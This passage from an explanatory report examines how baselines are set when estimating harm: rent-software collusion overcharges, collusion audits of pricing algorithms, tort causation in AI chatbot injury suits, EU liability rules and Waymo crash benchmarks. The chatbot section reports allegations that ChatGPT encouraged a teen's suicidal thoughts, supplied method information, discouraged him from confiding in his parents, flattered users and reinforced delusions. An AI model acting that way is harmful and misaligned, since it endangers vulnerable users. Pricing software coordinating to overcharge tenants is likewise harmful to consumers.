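The researchers next compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged more and had more empty flats. This pattern points to coordination, because faster responses alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs could also produce it, so the researchers built a model of tenants' choices in ten cities to test whether rents fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profits or the combined profits of everyone using the program.

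For 2009–2017, the data favoured a model in which RealPage's users maximised their combined profits and LRO's users separately did the same. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the 1.96 threshold for significance. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the merger, the statistic for full coordination among all users was 1.48, too low to decide between the models.

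Calder-Wang and Kim put the resulting overcharge at about $25 per flat per month in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper reports $1.5 billion a year. If all users of the merged company's programs had coordinated fully, the overcharge would have been $53 per flat per month.

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, reached a much higher figure. CEA's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the overcharge at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion. These estimates were based on average rents for whole metropolitan areas and a simulation that drew on an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's work.

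In a technical appendix, CEA (2024) took an elasticity of 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together, because tenants can leave one building more easily than they can leave the whole market. The elasticity for a group of landlords lies between the two, depending on the group's share of the market. A simplified version with one program, used for a quarter of a city's apartments at a rent of $1,750, works like this:

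1. The group's elasticity is 0.75 × 4.79 + 0.25 × 1.93 = 4.08.
2. If $1,750 is the group's most profitable rent, the formula for the margin implies a cost of about $1,321.
3. With that cost and an elasticity of 4.79, a landlord acting alone would charge about $1,669.
4. The overcharge is the difference, $81.

Small changes in the inputs greatly affect the estimated overcharge. Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 version has elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30, and using these in the same four steps raises the overcharge to $137.

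This method also cannot show whether landlords coordinated, because step 2 assumes that they did. It therefore finds an overcharge wherever anyone uses the software. CEA acknowledges that the cost of coordination should not be attributed to the software if landlords would have coordinated without it.

Calder-Wang and Kim's lower figure deserves more weight as an estimate of the effect in 2019, because they tested for coordination and modelled which buildings tenants saw as alternatives. They found that 79% of households leaving a building in their data chose a rental that was not in the data, so coordinating landlords would have recaptured only a minority of the tenants they drove away. Some of the gap between the two figures may also reflect changes between 2019 and 2023. Both studies describe their totals as probable lower bounds because they leave out rent increases at buildings that did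 not use the software, but this holds only if the software's users did coordinate.

There is also disagreement about what the landlords should know in the comparison world. Landlords who pool private data but set rents independently can still charge different rents from landlords who share nothing. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a model to separate the effects of shared information and collusion. A court that considers the data sharing itself unlawful should remove both effects from its baseline, while one that objects only to coordination should leave the shared information in.

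### High prices without threats

So far, the competitive price has been the one sellers would reach if each pursued its own profit without threatening to punish competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, shows that near-monopoly prices can also fit this description.

In the simplest model, two sellers with no costs choose prices up to 1, and the cheaper one gets every customer. Customers always buy, so the monopoly price is 1. With 100 possible prices, the one-shot equilibrium price is at most 0.02. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have. The other then chooses a strategy that does well against that algorithm.

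Suppose the second seller draws its price at random, with a 0.37/x chance of exceeding any level x between 0.37 and 1. If the first seller charges 0.50, it wins 74% of the time and earns 0.37 on average. If it charges just under 1, it wins only 37% of the time but still averages 0.37. It gains nothing by charging less, and the second seller can adjust the probabilities slightly to make the highest price the first seller's best choice. The first seller's algorithm then settles near 1. The second seller wins the other 63% of sales at lower prices and also earns about 0.37, so customers pay about 0.74 on average.

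The second seller never sets its prices in response to the first seller's, so it cannot use them as a threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay at some constant fraction of the monopoly level for any no-regret algorithm and a wide range of replies. In their numerical results, that fraction is 0.74 or more. For a stricter class of algorithms, they also prove that a pairing exists in which neither seller could gain by switching algorithms.

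This makes the benchmark ambiguous because the market now has two possible equilibria. If sellers choose prices, the equilibrium price is near zero, but if they choose algorithms and leave them running, it can be near the monopoly price. An economist who removes only the threats from the comparison world might find the same high price and conclude that customers lost nothing.

High prices are easier to sustain in the model than in many markets because it has only two sellers, customers never stop buying, and the first seller keeps its algorithm whatever happens. The model shows that prices can exceed the competitive level without threats, but not how often this happens in real markets.

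### An audit that needs no competitive price

Regulators could instead ask whether each seller was earning as much profit as it could, given its competitors' prices. A seller that colludes to keep its price high usually passes up profit it could make by undercutting the others. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turn this idea into a statistical test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*.

The test measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one, while everyone else's prices stayed the same. In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, the first seller earns 0.171 per customer. It could have earned 0.177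 by charging 0.52, so its regret is 0.006. The auditor can find this regret without knowing the competitive price.

The audit checks each price separately because sellers may know something about their customers. Suppose the first seller recognises customers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as the second seller. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so it would pass a simpler regret test. But whenever it charged 0.66, it could have earned more by charging 0.60, which the calibrated test detects.

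For a seller with cost c, the formula is

R(c) = Σₚ max_q (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) × [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, πₜ(p) is the probability that the seller's program chose price p in round t, and xₜ(p) is the amount the seller would have sold at that price. The formula finds the best replacement q for each price p and adds up the gains.

The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. The seller's program records the probability of each price, the price it actually drew and the amount sold.
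2. The auditor estimates sales at other prices from the rounds in which the program happened to choose them, giving more weight to rare prices.
3. For each cost the seller might plausibly have, the auditor calculates the regret and then keeps the lowest figure.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level, r.

The original test requires the program to try every possible price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement, since a shop might have innocent reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For a price the program never tried, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price it did try, because raising a price should not increase sales. If the program tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. These assumptions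 give the highest regret consistent with the records, so a seller cannot pass by leaving out unfavourable data.

Hartline and colleagues describe the audit as consequentialist. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and an honest one passes if it ends up running the honest one. The audit therefore fits outcome-based accountability, but it still uses a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what one seller would have earned at other prices instead of the competitive price.

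### What the audit misses

The biggest unknown is the seller's cost. In the example above, a price of 0.60 would be the seller's best choice if its cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.10. Hartline and colleagues tested this problem by running two Q-learning programs for a million rounds, 100 times. The programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.10, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would fail a test with a limit of 0.006. If the regulator considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, the estimate would fall to about 0.003 and the seller would pass.

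Regulators could narrow the range by studying the industry, or by requiring shared software to record the cost each client enters. But this brings back part of the cost-plus method that the audit was supposed to avoid.

Sellers can also pass by consistently ignoring information that would have led them to lower prices. A monopolist can pass too, because its high price is its most profitable one. But a seller with a badly designed program can fail without colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good pricing programs are readily available.

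The audit works only if regulators apply it to every seller. In the example without threats, the first seller would pass, because its algorithm responds well to the second seller's prices. The second would fail, since it often charges much less than it needs to.

The method needs so much data that it could be unusable in many markets. With ten possible prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, a minimum probability of 1% for each price and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees a reliable result only after about 170 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues say the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. A landlord who signs 200 leases a year could not produce enough data for the guarantee to apply.

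The comparison also faces a legal objection. The audit holds competitors' prices fixed, so a firm that keeps its price high because it expects others to match any cut will show regret. American courts have generally allowed firms to take such reactions into account. In a 1988 case quoted by Hartline and colleagues, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit would in effect impose that order on firms that use pricing programs.

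Even when it works, the audit produces only a pass or a fail. A customer seeking compensation would still need an estimate of the competitive price.

### Harrington's test and proposed prohibition

The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed looking at the software instead. When several competitors share a program, he starts from the developer's incentives. As Calder-Wang and Kim summarise his argument, the developer should want to recommend competitive prices, because higher ones could put clients off. This suggests comparing the recommended price with the best price for a single client acting alone. If the recommended price is higher and clients still accept it, independent choice becomes a less convincing explanation.

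Calder-Wang and Kim note that coordinated prices bring in more profit as more landlords join, so a developer could use those profits to show existing clients that the software is valuable. Clients might then keep a program that recommends high prices without having agreed to coordinate. The test can reveal a coordinated result, but a court that requires an agreement would need further evidence. The test also needs an estimate of the independent price, so it has the same problems as the simulations.

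For programs that learn to collude by themselves, Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, most obviously a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. Investigators could read the program's code or run it on invented market data to see how it responds. Such a ban would cover the case that troubled Kuenzler, in which firms coordinate without communicating, and no one would have to calculate an overcharge before finding a violation.

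Hartline and colleagues doubt that either kind of inspection would be reliable. Investigators can learn little from a neural network's code about how it will behave, and they can test it in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet. A developer could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. The example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raises a different problem, because a ban on programs that punish price cuts would permit both of its sellers.

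### Rent software and the law in December 2026

American courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways, which require different amounts of evidence about prices. Under the per se rule, price-fixing is illegal whatever its effect. Under the rule of reason, a court examines whether the agreement harmed competition, so the comparison price can determine liability as well as damages.

Courts have disagreed about which rule fits shared rent software. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the federal court hearing the renters' case against RealPage chose the rule of reason, noting that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed all their pricing decisions to the software. In December 2024, a federal court in Seattle took the per se approach in a case against Yardi, another software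 company.

The renters' case ended without a trial. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved the settlements with RealPage and landlords, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The total of nearly $360 million is less than a tenth of CEA's estimate for 2023 alone, and less than a third of one year's overcharge at Calder-Wang and Kim's rate. But a settlement also reflects the risk of losing, so its size is not evidence that either estimate was too high.

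The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. The announced terms allow the company to train its pricing models on landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old. Landlords have also settled with public authorities. LivCor, for example, agreed to pay $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

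Several cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a judge's ruling that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders, but that the renters' settlements bar claims on behalf of their residents. A precise estimate of the overcharge matters less in those cases, since fines and orders do not have to match each tenant's loss. A separate group of states disputes RealPage's argument that its federal settlement ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District of Columbia's own case has cancelled the jury trial date of March 29, 2027.

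Some legislators have regulated the software directly. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting programs that use competitors' private data. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 prohibits landlords from using software to coordinate rents. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. Under rules like these, an authority can prove a violation from how a firm used the software, but a tenant who wants money back still has to show what the rent would otherwise have been.

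## Deciding what would have happened to one injured person

An economist can estimate a tenant's overcharge from average rents, because landlords who use the same program probably raise most of their rents by similar amounts. But most people who use a flawed AI system come to no harm, while a few are badly hurt, so a court hearing an injury case has to decide whether this particular person would otherwise have been safe.

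### The but-for test

Courts usually start with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct or the product's defect. In a civil case, the claimant has to show a probability above 50% that it would not have happened.

However, the court can take "without" to mean a world with no AI system or one in which the system works properly. Suppose that Maria, who is 58, feels chest pain at two in the morning and calls the AI advice line. Because of a defect, the system mistakes her symptoms for indigestion and tells her to rest. She has a heart attack that prompt treatment would have prevented. The old nurses' line closed at midnight, and Maria had texted her sister that she would go to bed if nobody answered.

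Maria is no worse off than she would have been without the system, since she would have gone to bed and had the same heart attack. She is worse off than she would have been with a working system, because she would have called an ambulance. Both comparisons reverse if the system gives her the right advice and her ambulance then crashes.

| What happened | Compared with no system | Compared with a system without the defect |
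|---|---|---|
| The system told Maria to rest, and she had a heart attack | Same injury, so the system is not a cause | No injury, so the defect is a cause |
| The system told her to call an ambulance, and it crashed | No injury, so the system is a cause | Same injury, so the defect is not a cause |

Negligence and product liability use the right-hand column, because the claimant must connect her injury to the carelessness or the defect. The dynamite cases have no carelessness or defect to correct in the comparison world, so the court compares the blasting with no blasting. A law that made AI companies liable for results without requiring a defect would face the same problem. Its drafters would have to specify the comparison world, and if they chose a world without the system, Maria would lose her claim for the heart attack.

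After a claimant proves causation, the court sets the damages by making a second comparison, between her life since the injury and the life she would have had without it. If Maria's heart disease would have forced her to retire at 60 anyway, she can claim only two years of lost earnings.

### Alternative designs and strict liability

American claimants often have to describe in detail a safer version of the product. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many state courts follow, set out the usual test in 1998. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and failing to use it made the product not reasonably safe.

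Maria's lawyers might propose a system that sends every caller with chest pain to hospital. They would need to show that the company could have built it at the time, that its benefits justified its drawbacks, including false alarms, and that it would have helped Maria. A system that sent every caller with any pain to hospital would also have saved her, but it would have overwhelmed the hospital, so it is not a reasonable alternative.

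AI developers can test an alternative more directly than most manufacturers can. An expert can give the repaired system Maria's exact words and see how it replies, repeating the test many times if the replies vary. In a long conversation, this works only up to the first reply that differs from the original. After that, the user might have written something else, so the rest of the transcript can't reliably show what would have happened.

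Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must still prove causation. Otherwise the maker of a defective system would have to insure its users against every misfortune. The alternative-design test brings back something close to a question of care, because a careful designer would also weigh the costs and benefits of a design. California also lets claimants prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They then don't need to show an alternative design, but they must still show that the defect caused the injury.

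### When another cause would have been enough

The but-for test leads to an absurd result when two causes are each sufficient to produce the harm. In a Minnesota case of 1920, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither passes the test, so nobody is liable. The court allowed the railway to be held liable if its fire was a material element in the damage. American courts now generally treat each sufficient cause as a cause of the harm.

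This matters when a developer argues that another company's model would have done the same harm. Both fires were actually burning, but the claimant never used the rival model. A court should also treat the two versions of this argument differently.

A claim that a chatbot was defective should compare what happened with what would have happened if the user had the same chatbot without the flaw. The developer may argue instead that if its chatbot had not existed, the user would have chosen a rival's chatbot with the same flaw. That is the wrong comparison because it removes the whole chatbot rather than just the flaw, and with the flaw fixed, the user would have had less reason to go elsewhere.

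In the other version, the developer accepts that its model should have refused a request but says that the user would then have got the same answer from a rival model. This claim about what one person would have done needs evidence. A court could look at whether he had an account with another company, whether he gave up after earlier refusals, and how the rival's model answered such requests at the time. Even strong evidence might not be enough if the rival's answer would also have been wrongful, because accepting the argument would then let every developer escape liability by pointing to the others. The court in the fire case avoided that result, but courts have not settled whether the argument works for chatbots.

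The argument may still reduce the damages. In a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wires and was electrocuted. The court held that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the company should pay only for the loss of whatever life he would have had left. But he had already begun to fall. A developer would have to show that the other harm was similarly imminent, and the availability of another chatbot is not enough to show that.

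### Asbestos and causes that nobody can identify

Many asbestos workers breathed the dust while working for several employers and then developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors could not tell whose dust had caused the cancer, so no worker could prove that any one employer was probably responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), Britain's House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had wrongfully and materially increased the worker's risk.

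Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma, so a victim can recover the full amount from any liable employer. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld full liability for an employer whose dust had added only 18% to the risk a woman already faced from asbestos in the general air.

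California's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). It held that a claimant must show that a company's asbestos was a substantial factor in the total dose that created the risk of cancer, without having to prove that the company's fibres started the tumour.

Under rules like these, a developer gains little by proving that a second chatbot also endangered the user, because that only adds another contributor. But judges made these exceptions for cases where the evidence could not exist, and British courts have kept theirs narrow. Chat logs usually record which system wrote what, so the uncertainty is about how the user would have responded to a different answer. That is a more ordinary problem of proof and a weaker reason for an exception.

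### Losing a chance

Sometimes a claimant can prove only that the defendant worsened their odds. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital missed his hip injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been permanently disabled even with correct treatment, and awarded a quarter of the full damages for the lost 25% chance. The House of Lords overturned the award because the disability had probably been unavoidable from the start.

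Some American states compensate for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival. The jury valued the full loss from his death at $875,000, and the award for the lost chance was 37.5% of this, or $328,125. The state's highest court approved the method but limited its ruling to medical malpractice. A California appeal court refused to adopt the approach in 1991.

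If a safe reply would have given a chatbot's user a 30% chance of avoiding an injury, the ordinary rule gives him nothing, while the Massachusetts method would give him 30% of his loss. The Massachusetts method fits outcome-based accountability better because the developer pays for the difference it probably made. It also reduces the effect of errors in the baseline. Raising the estimated chance from 49% to 51% moves the user from no compensation to full compensation under the ordinary rule, but adds only 2% of the loss under the Massachusetts method.

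### Applying population evidence to one person

Statistics on many people often provide the best evidence of what a product does. Suppose that an AI system's users would normally have suffered 200 injuries of a certain kind in a year, but 300 occurred. The relative risk, or RR, is the actual rate of injury divided by the expected rate, which here is 300/200 = 1.5. The chance that the system caused a given claimant's injury is then

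probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%

The formula divides the 100 excess injuries by the total of 300. Nobody can tell which 100 people suffered the excess injuries, so each claimant has a one-third chance of being one of them. All 300 can sue, but they will all lose if they have no other evidence, even though the system injured about 100 of them.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

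- The expected number must be right for these users. If people who were already ill were more likely to choose the system, it did not cause the whole excess.
- The system must not have prevented any injuries. If it prevented 50 of the expected 200, it must have caused 150 of the 300, and the probability rises to 50%.
- The system must not have brought forward injuries that would have happened later in the year. A person whom it injured in March, and who would otherwise have been injured in November, counts among the expected 200.
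- The claimant must be typical of the users in the statistics.

If the expected number is right, the average probability for the group is at least 33%, and it may be higher if the second or third assumption is false. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not prove that the system probably didn't cause an injury.

A relative risk of 2 matters because it gives a probability of exactly 50% that the AI caused a given person's injury. If each injury costs $1 million, 200 injuries were expected without the AI, and claimants have only the statistics, what the developer owes depends heavily on whether the evidence puts the relative risk above or below 2.

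| Injuries that occurred | Excess injuries | Probability of causation | Bill under the 50% rule | Bill in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 33% | $0 | $100 million |
| 390 | 190 | 49% | $0 | $190 million |
| 410 | 210 | 51% | $410 million | $210 million |

Changing the expected number can also change the outcome. If there were 300 actual injuries and an expert persuades the court that only 140 were expected, the probability rises to 53% and every claimant wins. Both sides therefore have good reason to argue about what the users were like before they used the system.

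Individual evidence can distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones. Suppose records show that 90 of the injured people received plainly dangerous advice, and that only 30 of them would have been injured anyway. Their probability of causation is 60/90, or 67%. Of the other 210 people, 170 would have been injured anyway, so their probability is 19%. The totals are unchanged, but the 90 people now have a case.

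Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the threshold. In 1995, a federal appeal court rejected claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, partly because the claimants' experts could not show that it more than doubled the risk. Three years earlier, New Jersey's Supreme Court had held in an asbestos case that a smaller increase could be enough when combined with evidence about the individual. The second approach makes better use of the evidence, because the relative risk describes an average user and the court is judging one person. The British asbestos rule departs further from the threshold. In *Sienkiewicz*, the relative risk of 1.18 gives a probability of causation of only 15%, but the employer had to pay in full.

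### Lawsuits over chatbots, suicide and self-harm

These questions arise in a growing number of lawsuits against chatbot companies. Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten known cases against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. Seven of the ten people concerned had died by suicide.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's role-playing chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product where they concerned its design. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any jury ruled on causation. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families in many of these cases, still listed the case as active in February.

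In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought *Raine* and eleven other suits together and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the coordinated proceeding. No jury appears to have reached a verdict on causation in any of these cases.

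The Raines' claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Their complaint also suggests an alternative design. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it alleges that OpenAI has technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The court can therefore compare what happened with a definite alternative, in which Adam Raine still had ChatGPT but it stopped those conversations.

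Other claimants blame more general features. The lawyers who sought coordination told the Superior Court of California that ChatGPT fostered dependency through its memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. Fixing each feature would give a different product to compare with the real one. Removing its memory might have changed little for a user harmed by its flattery, so the claimants will need to say which changes would have mattered to each person.

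OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company mainly argues that Raine had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors dating from several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

How much a user's existing vulnerability matters to the baseline depends on whether the chatbot adds a fixed amount to a person's risk or multiplies it. Suppose the normal risk of some injury is 1 in 10,000 and a chatbot raises it to 3 in 10,000, giving a probability of causation of 67%. A vulnerable user starts with a risk of 10 in 10,000. If the chatbot adds the same 2 in 10,000 to his risk, the probability of causation falls to 17%. If it triples his risk, the probability is still 67%. A history of suicidal thoughts therefore can't settle whether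 the chatbot caused the injury without evidence about which pattern is closer to the truth. Tort law also generally requires defendants to take victims as they find them, so vulnerability alone is no defence.

The second point would be strong if the proposed repair were more messages urging him to seek help, since more than 100 such messages had not prevented his death. It is much weaker against a design that ended the conversation. The messages could even help his parents, by showing that the system had often detected the danger and continued the conversation.

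The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, has tried to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This lowers the number of deaths one would expect among people like him, but not to zero, because investigators can't find a cause for some suicides. The content of the conversations will therefore matter too.

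The same conversations can also raise a separate causal question for each person who died. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Adams's estate sued in state court, and a second suit, in federal court, concerns Soelberg's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the second suit in April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's. For example, a safeguard against violence towards others might have prevented her death but not his.

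A claim that passes the but-for test may still fail, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the legal chain of responsibility, with exceptions such as when the defendant's conduct produced an uncontrollable impulse. In suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and also says that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Whether it is a product remains an open question in many states. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software as a service, and predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation.

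Public authorities may avoid much of this argument. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Consumer-protection laws often allow a state to seek penalties for deception without proving what would have happened to each user.

### Presumptions in the EU's new directive

European lawmakers have made causation easier to prove. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability for defective products, expressly including software. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations.

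| What the court presumes | When it must do so |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| A causal link | The claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

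The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In Maria's case, once she proved that the system failed to recognise heart attacks, the court would presume that the failure caused her injury. The company would then have to show that she would have been injured anyway, for example because no ambulance could have reached her in time. The presumption doesn't change the comparison world, but it means the company loses if nobody can tell what would have happened there.

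The effect on the 300 injured users is less certain. If they prove a defect and their injuries are typical of it, the court must presume causation for all of them, including the 200 or so who would have been injured anyway. The developer could reply that each injury had a 67% chance of happening without the defect. The directive does not specify whether such a statistic is enough to rebut the presumption. If it is, all 300 could lose. Otherwise, the developer could pay for three times the harm it caused.

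Two other provisions limit arguments based on comparisons. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or later appears, so a claimant can't win just by showing that a rival's chatbot is safer. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the company's liability, a rule that would weaken the defence OpenAI has raised in Florida. But a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

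Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so companies that frequently update their models may dispute when a revised model became a new product. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

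## Measuring human performance as the benchmark

When an AI system takes over work that people do, evaluators compare it with a human baseline, much as a court asks what a reasonable person would have done. The result depends on which people the evaluators choose, what tools those people have and which tasks they do.

Suppose an AI system that fills in tax returns makes a serious mistake on 6 of every 100. Taxpayers working alone make a serious mistake on 20 of every 100, taxpayers with ordinary software on 8, and accountants on 3. The system does better than taxpayers, with or without software, but worse than accountants. The gap between the system and accountants may be wider on comparable returns, because people take their hardest returns to accountants. On the simple returns the system handles, accountants might make a serious mistake on only 1 of every 100.

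An average worker is the right comparison for finding out what changes when a system replaces the people now doing the job, but a careful or expert worker is better for deciding whether the system meets the standard its users are owed. Driverless cars are the best-documented case because American states have long recorded human crashes and one company publishes its mileage.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

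Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table covers crashes in which anyone reported an injury, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who was at fault.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
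|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human injury crash rate there is 3.4 times as high. Leaving San Francisco out would lower the overall reduction from 82% to 73%.

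Waymo had to make several decisions to arrive at the human rates, including how severe a crash must be to count. Waymo had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected at the human rate. It has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

Drivers also don't report every crash to the police. A federal estimate that Waymo uses puts the unreported share at 60% for property-damage crashes and 32% for injury crashes. Waymo must report any injury that someone alleges, so it raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

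Minor crashes are even harder to match. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, and few people would call the police about such a bump. Since June 2025, federal rules have let companies leave some crashes with under $1,000 of damage unreported, but not if the driverless car struck something. No records of human drivers' crashes follow the same rule, so Waymo (2025) announced that it would stop comparing crash rates that include every level of severity.

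Towing can overstate the severity of automated vehicle crashes, because operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Counting every tow made the share of serious crashes that involved reversing look 10.3 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the driverless group.

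Waymo's crash rate counts each Waymo vehicle in a crash, so the human rate must also count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the rate for crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The human drivers used for comparison should be on similar roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. With data up to July 2024, this weighting raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, according to Waymo. The company can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

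### Recomputing the result with other human rates

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021–2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

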